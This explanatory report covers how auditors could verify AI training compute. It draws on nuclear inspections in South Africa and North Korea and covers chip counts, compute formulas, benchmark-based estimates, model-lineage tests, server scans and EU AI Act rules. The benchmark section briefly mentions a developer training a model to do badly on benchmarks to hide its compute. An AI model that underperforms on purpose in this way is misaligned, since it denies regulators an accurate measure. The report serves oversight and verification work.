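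Information may also be missing from the records on purpose. Brooks distinguishes information withheld from early documents from information removed from later ones. An auditor can look for removals by comparing archived versions of a model card or web page. If the first version gives the number of chips used in training and the next does not, the developer may have corrected a mistake or decided to keep the number secret. In either case, the auditor can ask the developer about that specific figure.

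### Three chip counts for one building

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many H100s a company held in its only data centre on 1 January 2026. The auditor has three records:

- a building permit from March 2025 for a site with a total electrical demand of 12 MW, including cooling
- an invoice from September 2025 for 512 servers with eight H100s each, which makes 4,096 chips
- a company announcement from October 2025 of a "10,000-GPU cluster" (GPUs are the type of chip to which the H100 belongs)

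An invoice is strong evidence of the minimum number of chips a company has acquired, provided that the auditor got it from the supplier and someone who saw the servers confirms they arrived. The invoice alone is not enough, because chip smugglers have falsified shipping papers. It also doesn't show the maximum, because the company could have bought more chips elsewhere.

The permit is moderately good evidence for a maximum chip count. Cooling and electrical losses might add between 20% and 40% to the computing equipment's demand, which leaves 8.6 to 10 MW for the equipment. At 1.3 kW per chip, the building could run between 6,600 and 7,700 H100s. The architect calculated the demand for a full building, and the company may have filled only half of it.

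The announcement is weak evidence for the number of chips. Ten thousand H100s would need 13 MW before cooling, which is more than the permit allows for the whole site. The company may have been counting chips it planned to buy. A satellite image could show whether the building was finished by October. The announcement does suggest that the company wanted more chips than the invoice covers, so the auditor should ask other suppliers about deliveries.

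The auditor can therefore give a range of about 4,100 to 7,700 chips. Averaging the three figures, which would give about 7,300, would be a mistake because one is a count of purchases, one is a limit on the building and one may be a plan. The range is also valid only if the chips stayed where they were. If the company had lent 1,000 of them to an affiliate in December, the minimum would be too high.

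If the auditor only wants to know which rules might apply to the company, a range this wide may still be enough, and finding the exact number is probably not worth the effort. At the useful rate of 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, 4,100 H100s would take about 71 days to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 7,700 would take about 38. Either way, the company could have trained a model above that threshold, so the auditor should ask what it trained. Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ would take more than a year even with 7,700 chips.

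### South Africa's enriched uranium

Nuclear inspectors have used these methods on real archives, with higher stakes and far more records. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October, it gave an inventory of its nuclear material and sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. In earlier cases the IAEA had tacitly assumed that a country's first inventory was complete, but this time its member states asked it to check.

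South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its inspection agreement took effect. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that the country's inventory listed hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium but did not mention a weapons programme.

The inspectors began with a sum. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that bombs and most reactors need. An enrichment plant turns it into a product with more uranium-235 and a much larger quantity of depleted uranium with less. Hardly any uranium-235 disappears on the way, so the two sides of this equation should match:

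uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

The right-hand side will be too small if the owner has hidden some of the product, or if someone has underestimated the uranium-235 left in the depleted uranium. For example, if a plant produces 99 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of only 0.02 percentage points in the measured share of uranium-235 will put the balance out by about 20 kg of uranium-235.

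*South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) reports an apparent discrepancy in the material balances at both of South Africa's enrichment plants, but does not give the amounts. The discrepancy at the pilot plant, which had produced the highly enriched uranium, was more worrying. The plant's managers had accounted for the product properly, but had no formal programme for checking measurements of the depleted uranium because they considered it worth little.

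The inspectors compared the declared production with the plant's operating records. South Africa at first offered only some of these. The team asked for more and received accounts, records of transfers between plants, and electricity consumption since 1980. Enrichment uses a lot of electricity, so a plant running secretly during a declared shutdown would probably have shown up in the figures. South Africa had to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. The records were consistent with each other and with the declared production.

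The inspectors also checked that the papers were authentic. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, former inspectors recall that outside agencies dated samples of the ink and paper and all got the same result. One inspector spent so long recalculating 15 years of operation by hand that he came to recognise the record-keepers' personal habits, which he did not believe anyone could fake. These checks were good evidence that the papers were old, but old records can still be incomplete. South Africa also withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers.

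In September 1992 the IAEA reported "no evidence" that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. Its inspectors had visited Vastrap, an Air Force target range in the Kalahari desert, where officials showed them a building they described as a store and workshop. The inspectors reported no evidence of nuclear tests there. On 24 March 1993 President de Klerk announced that South Africa had once had nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) confirmed that the country had dug two shafts for nuclear tests at Vastrap before abandoning the site in 1977. The inspectors' statement about tests was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the site had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

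South Africa's inventory may well have been complete, because it included the uranium from the bombs, but South Africa had left out what the uranium had been for. A register of AI chips could similarly list every chip in a country and contain no information about the models their owners had trained.

By September 1993 the inspectors had re-examined the periods when the pilot plant was shut down and studied chemical losses peculiar to its process. This work reduced the discrepancy so much that the IAEA considered the balance consistent with the uranium fed in. The IAEA also concluded that the plant could have produced roughly the declared amount of highly enriched uranium. The discrepancy at the other plant, which made uranium for power stations, was still unresolved.

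Later accounts of the case also need source criticism. The Belfer Center's 2014 summary attributes the agreement over highly enriched uranium to the counting of previously unreported material from the weapons programme. The IAEA attributed it to the operating records and found that the weapons material had returned to the civilian authority before the inspection agreement took effect. The IAEA's account deserves more weight because it comes from the people who did the audit and dates from the same year, although they had an interest in showing that their 1992 conclusion was sound.

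Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, says in the PNNL interviews that the inspectors would have had to raise the subject of weapons if South Africa had not. In his view, the country had more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could explain. He may be right, but the 1992 report does not mention this suspicion, and it is easier to recognize a clue after learning the answer. Accounts differ even on the number of bombs. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *在南非的核查* ("Verification in South Africa"), describe de Klerk's announcement as covering seven devices. The IAEA's more detailed report lists six finished devices, and a uranium core and some parts for a seventh.

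Some questions will probably never have an answer. South Africa's civilian authority and weapons builders kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons programme, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. South Africa also destroyed most of the programme's classified documents in the week before de Klerk's announcement. The IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries with no sign of undeclared nuclear material.

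### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory in May 1992. It declared about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. North Korea said it had separated the plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel, and chemists have to extract it before anyone can use it in a bomb.

In this case the inspectors could compare the declaration with physical samples. They wiped surfaces inside the sealed boxes where technicians had handled plutonium, and took samples of the waste. According to the inspectors' recollections in the PNNL interviews, the North Koreans agreed to this because they did not know how much the samples could reveal. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three inconsistencies.

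The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and not in a single campaign. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes nearly all the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. After *t* years, the ratio of the two is approximately:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485*t*) − 1

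This gives 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Dust from three different years therefore has measurably different ratios, even if it all came from the same kind of fuel.

The share of plutonium-240 also differed between the plutonium in the waste and the separated product. The shares should have matched if both had come from the same fuel rods. Finally, the IAEA calculated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, which implied higher plutonium production.

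North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the inspectors had not properly allowed for differences between fuel rods. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the sealed boxes. Even if North Korea had concealed something, the amount was unclear. The extra plutonium might amount to a few tens of grams if it came from a research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor at Yongbyon.

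Waste from the separation plant could have settled the question. American satellite photographs appeared to show two waste sites near the plant that somebody had disguised shortly before the inspections. At one, earth now covered the lower floor of a two-storey building. Inspectors who visited in September 1992, before they had this information, saw a one-storey building and no sign of a basement. When they asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused, saying both sites were military. In April 1993 the IAEA stated that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms" (*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993).

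The inspectors lost another source of evidence in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor. They had wanted to sample a few hundred fuel rods from known positions to find out whether the fuel had been there since 1986. North Korea offered to let them sample the rods later, in a storage pond, but they declined because nobody would then know where in the reactor each rod had been. Log files lose most of their value in the same way if nobody knows which machines they came from. How much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992 remains unsettled.

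### Estimating production from partial records

Albright estimates that North Korea might already have separated 6 to 13 kg of plutonium, and that the fuel it unloaded in 1994 contained 25 kg, give or take 8. The second estimate is uncertain by about a third either way, for a reactor whose approximate size and starting date were known. Albright adds that estimates of the separated plutonium may be too high, because no analyst wants to be the one who underestimated it.

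Most of the uncertainty about the unloaded fuel came from not knowing how the reactor had run. A reactor of this type makes very roughly one gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat it produces. At its full power of 25 MW, this one would need about 680 days to make 17 kg, 1,000 days to make 25 kg and 1,320 days to make 33 kg. It had existed for about 3,000 days by 1994, but outsiders did not know on how many of those days it had run or at what power.

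Physicists have since developed methods, called *nuclear archaeology*, that depend less on operating records. Neutrons gradually change the isotopes of trace elements, such as boron, in a reactor's graphite, so samples of the graphite can show roughly how much plutonium the reactor has made over its life, even if the fuel is gone. In 2008 the United States proposed using such methods to check a new North Korean plutonium declaration, but no one has inspected the main sites this way.

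The calculation for an AI cluster has the same form, with the number of chips in place of the reactor's size. Suppose a developer had 4,000 H100s for 90 days, but logs survive for only 60. During those 60 days, the chips were busy with one training run 80% of the time. At 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s per busy chip, the run used 6.6×10²⁴ FLOP in the logged period. In the other 30 days, the chips could have added between 0 and 4.1×10²⁴ FLOP.

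| Evidence | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|
| Surviving logs only | 6.6×10²⁴ to 1.08×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Logs, plus electricity readings which suggest that the chips were busy 45–65% of the time in the missing month | 8.5×10²⁴ to 9.3×10²⁴ FLOP |
| The same, if the useful rate per chip was anywhere from 3.5×10¹⁴ to 4.5×10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 7.4×10²⁴ to 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP |

With the electricity readings, the total seems to fall below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But the auditor does not know the useful rate exactly, and allowing for that uncertainty widens the range to include the threshold again. The efficiency of the training software then matters more than the missing logs, so the auditor would do better to ask for performance measurements from the 60 days with surviving logs than to keep searching for the other logs.

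All the figures in the last two rows also assume that the chips spent the missing month on the same training run, which the electricity readings cannot confirm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) expects that identifying what chips are doing from their power consumption will be difficult if the operator is trying to deceive the inspector. If the chips were doing something else that month, the run may have used as little as 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP.

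### Where the comparison with computing fails

If logs are missing, an auditor can't use the hardware to replace them. A chip that has spent a year training a model has the same composition as one that has spent the year answering customers' questions. Nothing builds up in it as americium does in plutonium, so an auditor can't take a sample and work out when a training run happened or how large it was.

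The logs are also easier to falsify than South Africa's paper. Anyone with control of a computer can change a file's contents and its date without leaving the mismatched ink or handwriting that can expose a forged paper record. An auditor therefore has to rely on copies that the operator could not reach, such as a cloud company's billing records, or on logs that the operator handed over at the time. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, can show that a log has not changed since the operator submitted the code, but not that the log was accurate to begin with.

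The most promising substitute for a physical sample is to repeat part of the training run. A developer would save copies of its model at intervals, and an inspector would choose one interval, run the declared program on the declared data, and check that the result matches the next saved copy. Scher and Thiergart propose combining this with "compute accounting", in which the data centre records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

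A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If an inspector verifies 6.8 million of these, the remaining 400,000 could have performed up to 5.8×10²³ FLOP at the usual rate. This is enough to train a model above the EU's general-purpose figure of 10²³ FLOP, but not one above 10²⁵. If the same number of hours went unverified every month, a developer could use them to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 17 months.

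None of this is ready for use against a developer determined to cheat. The inspector would need a computer that both sides trusted, because the developer would not want to hand over its model and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the detection of programs and data designed to pass the repeat test as an unsolved problem. It also suggests measuring a data centre's electricity use to check that the declared work adds up to the expected total, but this requires better estimates of how efficiently a given program can run.

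Compute accounting also covers only the chips an inspector knows about, and Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem. Models and datasets are no easier to balance than computing work, because their owner can copy them without using anything up. An auditor can, however, draw up a balance for chips, much as the inspectors did for South Africa's uranium, because each chip a factory makes has to be somewhere.

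## Finding unreported models and estimating their training compute

An auditor cannot draw up a balance of models, but outsiders can often estimate how many operations it took to train one, either from the model and its data or from the chips used.

### Two estimates of one training run

The parameter method multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 7×10¹⁰ × 1.5×10¹³ operations, or 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP.

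The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time and each chip's useful speed, as in the earlier conversion from chips to FLOP. If the developer of the same model used 4,096 H100s for 60 days at a useful speed of 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, the total is 8.5×10²⁴ FLOP.

The hardware estimate is about a third higher, for several possible reasons. The chips may have achieved 30% of their peak speed instead of 40%, which would make the two estimates equal. They may have spent 15 of the 60 days on failed attempts or other work. Or the developer may have trained the model on 20 trillion tokens and declared only 15 trillion. The auditor could use performance logs to check whether low utilisation explains the gap, but would need job records to rule out the other two explanations.

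Neither estimate reaches the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But for a model with 95 billion parameters trained on the same data, the parameter method would give 8.6×10²⁴ FLOP, and a hardware estimate a third higher would be about 1.15×10²⁵. The developer would have to notify the Commission according to the hardware estimate but not the parameter-based one. With a gap of this size, the two methods would disagree about notification for any model whose parameter-based estimate falls between about 7.4×10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

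The European Commission (2025) accepts either method and expects the provider to document its assumptions. With the 30% margin of error, a provider that reports 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP may have used up to 8.2×10²⁴, which is still below the threshold. One that reports 8.5×10²⁴ may have used up to 1.1×10²⁵, which is above it. The choice of method can therefore affect whether a provider's report looks borderline.

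### Inputs that mislead

Utilisation is usually the least certain number in the hardware method. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for training language models. For 4,096 H100s running for 60 days, that gives between 4.2×10²⁴ and 1.26×10²⁵ FLOP, so an auditor cannot tell from the chip count and dates alone whether the run crossed the threshold. The auditor also has to know the number format. Chips perform roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so assuming the wrong format may put the estimate off by a factor of two.

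For a *mixture-of-experts* model, the parameter method counts only the active parameters, because each token passes through only part of the network. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 20 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8×10²⁴ FLOP. An auditor who used the full 400 billion would get 3.6×10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the developer had broken the law.

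Repeated data causes the opposite error. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on a dataset of 61 billion tokens. One pass through the data would have taken about 10²¹ FLOP, but the developer made 164 passes, which brought the total to about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5×10²³ FLOP, above the EU's general-purpose threshold. Dataset size is therefore a poor guide to training compute. Model size isn't much better, since the Commission's examples include a model with 600 million parameters above that threshold and one with 3.8 billion below it.

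The two methods agree fairly well when auditors have good inputs. Erben and colleagues report that the estimates differ by at most a factor of two, even when analysts have to guess some of the numbers. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, and a detailed calculation that includes the extra work of handling long texts gives 4.06×10²⁵. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s, which would need about 67 days at the usual rate. This is plausible, since large training runs typically last two to four months.

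If anyone can download a model, an auditor can read the number of parameters from its files and may find the number of training tokens in its model card. Many developers of closed models publish neither number, so outsiders have to estimate training compute from what is known about the developer's chips or from how well the model performs.

### Inferring compute from performance

To check a declaration, Erben and colleagues would compare the provider's hardware and parameter estimates with each other and with the energy used in training. They concede that this would not detect fraud, because the provider supplies all the figures and can make them agree.

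Their report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre also proposes a check that could help detect both false declarations and undeclared runs. The regulator would flag models that perform unusually well for their stated compute. More compute generally makes a language model better at predicting text, which tends to raise its scores on standard tests, known as *benchmarks*. A regulator could therefore estimate a model's compute from its scores, without seeing any confidential information.

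Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, already does this for models whose developers publish too little. It collects the benchmark scores of models with known training compute and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score on each curve and takes the median. To measure the error, Epoch AI hid the compute of known models and estimated it from the rest:

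| Hidden model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0×10²⁴ | 4.6×10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10²⁴ | 3.4×10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10²⁴ | 1.5×10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3, largest model | 3.8×10²⁵ | 2.6×10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3, whole family hidden: smallest | 7.2×10²³ | 3.5×10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
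| The same: middle | 6.3×10²⁴ | 2.0×10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| The same: largest | 3.8×10²⁵ | 4.6×10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the models in the table were below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the method put two of them above it. Five models are too few for a reliable false-positive rate, but the result suggests that the method is of little use within a factor of two or three of the threshold.

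A regulator could limit false alarms by flagging only models that seem to have used more than five times their declared compute. If 5% of estimates are off by more than that factor, half too high and half too low, 200 honest models would produce about five false flags. But the test would miss many real violations. For example, a developer that trained a model with 2×10²⁵ FLOP and declared 9×10²⁴ would have understated its compute by a factor of only 2.2. If developers declare figures just under the threshold, the test would start to catch them at about 5×10²⁵ FLOP.

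These error rates also come from models that developers trained in a fairly conventional way. Newer training methods make the comparison harder.

A distilled model's declared compute leaves out the training of the larger model it learned from. If a distilled model took 3×10²⁴ FLOP but performs like a conventional model that took 2×10²⁵, the regulator would flag it for a sevenfold discrepancy even though the declaration was correct.

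**Synthetic data.** The legal total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is hard for outsiders to measure. Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and trains a new model on that tenth and some other text. The generation takes 8×10²⁴ FLOP. If training the new model takes another 3×10²⁴, the legal total is 1.1×10²⁵. An outsider who applied the parameter method to the new model would find only 3×10²⁴, because an outsider cannot tell from the finished dataset how much the developer discarded.

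Even the developer may not know a model's total training compute. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset made with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute use.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from the scores its answers receive. It's one of several ways to improve a model after the main training run. In an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. They put the compute used for fine-tuning at around 1% of the main run's, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. A developer that honestly declares 5×10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have a model that performs like an unimproved one trained with 2.5×10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have since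 put more compute into this stage, so the 2024 fine-tuning figures are probably too low for current models.

Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning, work through a problem at length before answering. This raises their benchmark scores without extra training, so Epoch AI does not estimate their training compute from benchmarks. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method no longer suits the models regulators worry about most.

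Better algorithms and data let newer models reach old scores with less compute. If the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of three each year, a curve based on last year's models would overestimate the compute of this year's models threefold. A curve two years out of date would overestimate it ninefold, enough to flag an ordinary model whose developer had reported honestly. Epoch AI did not use benchmarks to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model was newer than the ones used to fit the curves. Updating the curves requires recent models with known compute, and many leading developers no longer publish theirs.

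Distillation, reinforcement learning and efficiency gains all make honest developers look as if they are under-reporting, while a developer that really is under-reporting could train its model to do badly on the benchmarks. A flag is far too weak to justify a fine, but it is still a reasonable basis for a letter asking how the developer trained the model, since an honest developer can name the larger model it distilled or describe the reinforcement learning it used.

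### How many cases remain undecided

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that it believed were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that were probably below that threshold but that it could not confidently rule out. At the lower EU threshold of 10²³ FLOP, The Stack reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models, with another 126 possibly above it. Estimation left about two in five candidates undecided at each threshold. Developers have released many more models since then, so the share of undecided cases is more useful than the totals.

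Many of the 33 estimates are uncertain too. Epoch AI describes nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Six have central values of no more than 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, so an error of 20% could put them below the threshold.

Whether a model is listed as above the threshold can depend on one judgement, as it did for Inflection-2.5. Its developer said that training it took 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP. Inflection-2.5 would then have used 8.4×10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. But the developer had also said that the older Inflection-2 took 10²⁵ FLOP, and Inflection-2.5 did better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 and put it on the list. The assumption is reasonable, but a more efficient training method could also explain the better results.

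Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would resolve most of these cases but create others. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP, with a probable range of 5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶, which spans the proposed threshold.

### Models that nobody listed

An auditor can make these estimates only for models it knows exist. Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading laboratories, public rankings of benchmark scores, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It examined every recent release from seven developers known to have enough hardware, and looked more briefly at others. To find lesser-known developers, it looked for scores at least as good as those of the weakest model known to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It also checked two rankings that focus on Chinese models.

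This search would miss a model that few people downloaded and nobody tested. Epoch AI also warns that its counts become less complete as models get smaller, because developers are less likely to document small ones. An auditor interested in the 10²³ threshold therefore has to search Hugging Face directly. It lists more than two million models, but most are quick to rule out.

File size is a good place to start. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 35 GB if compressed to 4 bits. The Commission's examples go up to 36 trillion training tokens. With that much data, a model needs at least 46 billion active parameters to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but only about 460 million to reach 10²³. An auditor looking for systemic-risk models can therefore set aside nearly all the small files, while one looking for general-purpose models has to keep many more of them.

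Most of the remaining files are probably copies or modified versions of a few well-known models. Some uploaders will disclose this in the model card. Where they don't, the auditor has to find out whether they trained a new model or adapted somebody else's, because the Commission's rule for modified models may apply.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights, even if they learned from the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. An auditor with both models' weights can therefore compare them to check whether one was fine-tuned from the other.

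The comparison needs a baseline, because two unrelated models may look slightly similar by chance. The auditor can get this baseline by shuffling the order of the units inside a layer of one neural network, which doesn't change what the model does. If the two models match much better in their original order than in thousands of shuffled ones, they almost certainly have a common ancestor.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair, including pairs in which one or both models had been fine-tuned. It also developed a version for cases where someone has rearranged the weights to hide a model's origin, but that version does not give an exact false-positive rate.

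A large survey needs a low false-positive rate. Comparing 10,000 uploaded models with 50 well-known ones takes 500,000 tests. If one test in 1,000 wrongly indicates a relationship, the auditor will get about 500 false matches, but at a rate of one in ten million there would probably be none.

For a model that is only available through a website or programming interface, the auditor has to compare its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same output and compared this with the rate for unrelated models. The test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships, and 90% to 95% of those it reported were real. If 100 uploaded models derived from a particular one, a test with this accuracy would find about 85 of them and wrongly add between five and nine others.

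The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, so the error rates may not hold for the much larger models that the EU presumes to pose a systemic risk. Distillation could also cause errors, because a model trained on another model's answers may give similar ones without sharing any of its weights.

A positive result identifies the original model but not how much compute the modifier added, so the auditor has to estimate that and compare it with a third of the original compute. A negative result can be more important, because a large model with no known ancestor and no published training summary may have been trained from scratch without meeting the EU's requirements.

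### Surveys of exposed servers

Some models are never uploaded to a repository but run on servers that accept requests from anyone, often through Ollama, a free program for running models. If an Ollama server is left open to the internet, anyone who finds its address can request a list of the installed models, with their names, sizes and a code that identifies each file. Companies such as Shodan and Censys scan the internet continuously, so an auditor can search their records for Ollama's characteristic response.

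Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (2025) found more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers through a search of Shodan, and about a fifth of them had models ready to use. *Silent Brothers* (SentinelLABS and Censys, 2026) counted about 175,000 in 130 countries over 293 days. The totals differ so much partly because the first came from a limited search and the second from months of repeated scans. A long survey can count the same computer several times if its address changes, and both methods can include decoys that security researchers set up to attract hackers.

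Auditors can't calculate from a scan what share of models it missed, because servers behind firewalls don't respond. Companies normally keep their most valuable models behind firewalls, and a developer hiding a model would have particular reason to do the same. Exposed servers mostly hold copies of popular open models, and the servers' owners generally have nothing to report. The occasional useful find is a large file whose name and code match no public release.

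The auditor should note the details of such a file and ask the owner about it. A lineage test would require downloading or running the model, and doing either without permission could be illegal.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission does not always need to determine how much compute a model used, because it can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if the provider used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, allows the provider to ask for a reassessment later.

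The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, and its work includes classifying models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The European Commission has also said, in preliminary guidance on AI agents, that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Designation therefore suits a distilled model that took 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train but performs like a much larger one. Its provider has declared the compute correctly and broken no rule, but the Commission can still impose the heavier duties, which apply as soon as it informs the provider of the decision.

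If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the Commission can designate its model too, but the duties then apply from the date on which the model met the conditions, and the provider may have to pay a fine. To designate a model on the basis of compute, the Commission has to show that its training compute passed 10²⁵ FLOP. If the best outside estimate is 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, give or take a factor of two, the true figure could be below the threshold, so a designation based on capabilities would be easier to defend.

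The provider of a model designated for its capabilities can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. The release of newer models may well be one, because the European Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. A model that matched the most advanced ones in January may no longer do so in July.

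## Tracing chips from factory to owner

Even a developer that keeps its model private needs chips to train it, and only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. An auditor can therefore start at the factories, where totals are easiest to estimate, and follow the chips to their owners. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from smuggling investigations. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which has given prosecutors, journalists and researchers a reason to look for missing chips.

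### The records along the way

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the arithmetic. Three companies produce the fast memory that sits beside it, and TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins the two. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production. Many more companies operate further along the supply chain, and their records are harder to collect.

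| Stage | Main companies | Records | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | TSMC | Wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) made for each customer | The most chips a designer could have made |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Deliveries to each customer | A second limit on the number of chips |
| Packaging and testing | Mainly TSMC | Units that passed their tests | A nearly exact count of finished chips |
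| Chip designer | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Sales and serial numbers | The first buyer, often a server maker |
| Server maker | Super Micro, Dell and others | Which chips went into which server, and the delivery address | The declared destination |
| Distributor | Many smaller companies | Invoices and customs entries | The next buyer |
| Data centre | The owner or a landlord | Equipment lists and installation reports | Where the chips were on a given date |

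An auditor can check records from the early stages against one another. Suppose a chip needs five stacks of memory, and memory makers delivered 5.5 million stacks for it, enough for up to 1.1 million chips. If the designer reports making only a million, the remaining stacks may be in a warehouse, in units that failed their tests, or in chips the designer left out of its report. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar comparison as a check on its estimates of chip sales.

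Each company after the chip designer in the supply chain usually knows only its own supplier and customer. An auditor has to trace chips from one company to the next, and cannot trace them past the first company that has no records or has falsified them.

### The chip balance

A *chip balance* is a subtraction like the one that nuclear inspectors made for South Africa's uranium:

unexplained remainder = chips produced − chips traced to an owner − chips scrapped − chips in stock

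Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to give a worldwide version. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, Chinese companies, which Epoch AI groups together, hold 1.12 million, and a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners holds 3.36 million.

These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents in *AI Chip Owners*, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total. That implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, which is consistent with Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

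Anyone looking for physical chips needs to know whether a figure counts chips or H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it supplies to Google, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives their capacity as 2 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would contain 40,000 chips.

The balance describes the end of 2025. Epoch AI's more recent data shows that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the world total was much larger by late 2026. The calculation below uses the older figures because they cover both production and ownership.

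Assume that the production figure could be wrong by 10% and the traced figure by 5%. The errors are then about 2.0 million and 0.8 million. If they are independent, they combine as follows:

√(2.0² + 0.8²) ≈ 2.2 million

The remainder is therefore 4.5 million, give or take 2.2 million. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would raise it to 4.6 million, too small a change to detect given that error. To detect a cluster of that size from the balance alone, an auditor would need a combined error of about 50,000, or 0.25% of production.

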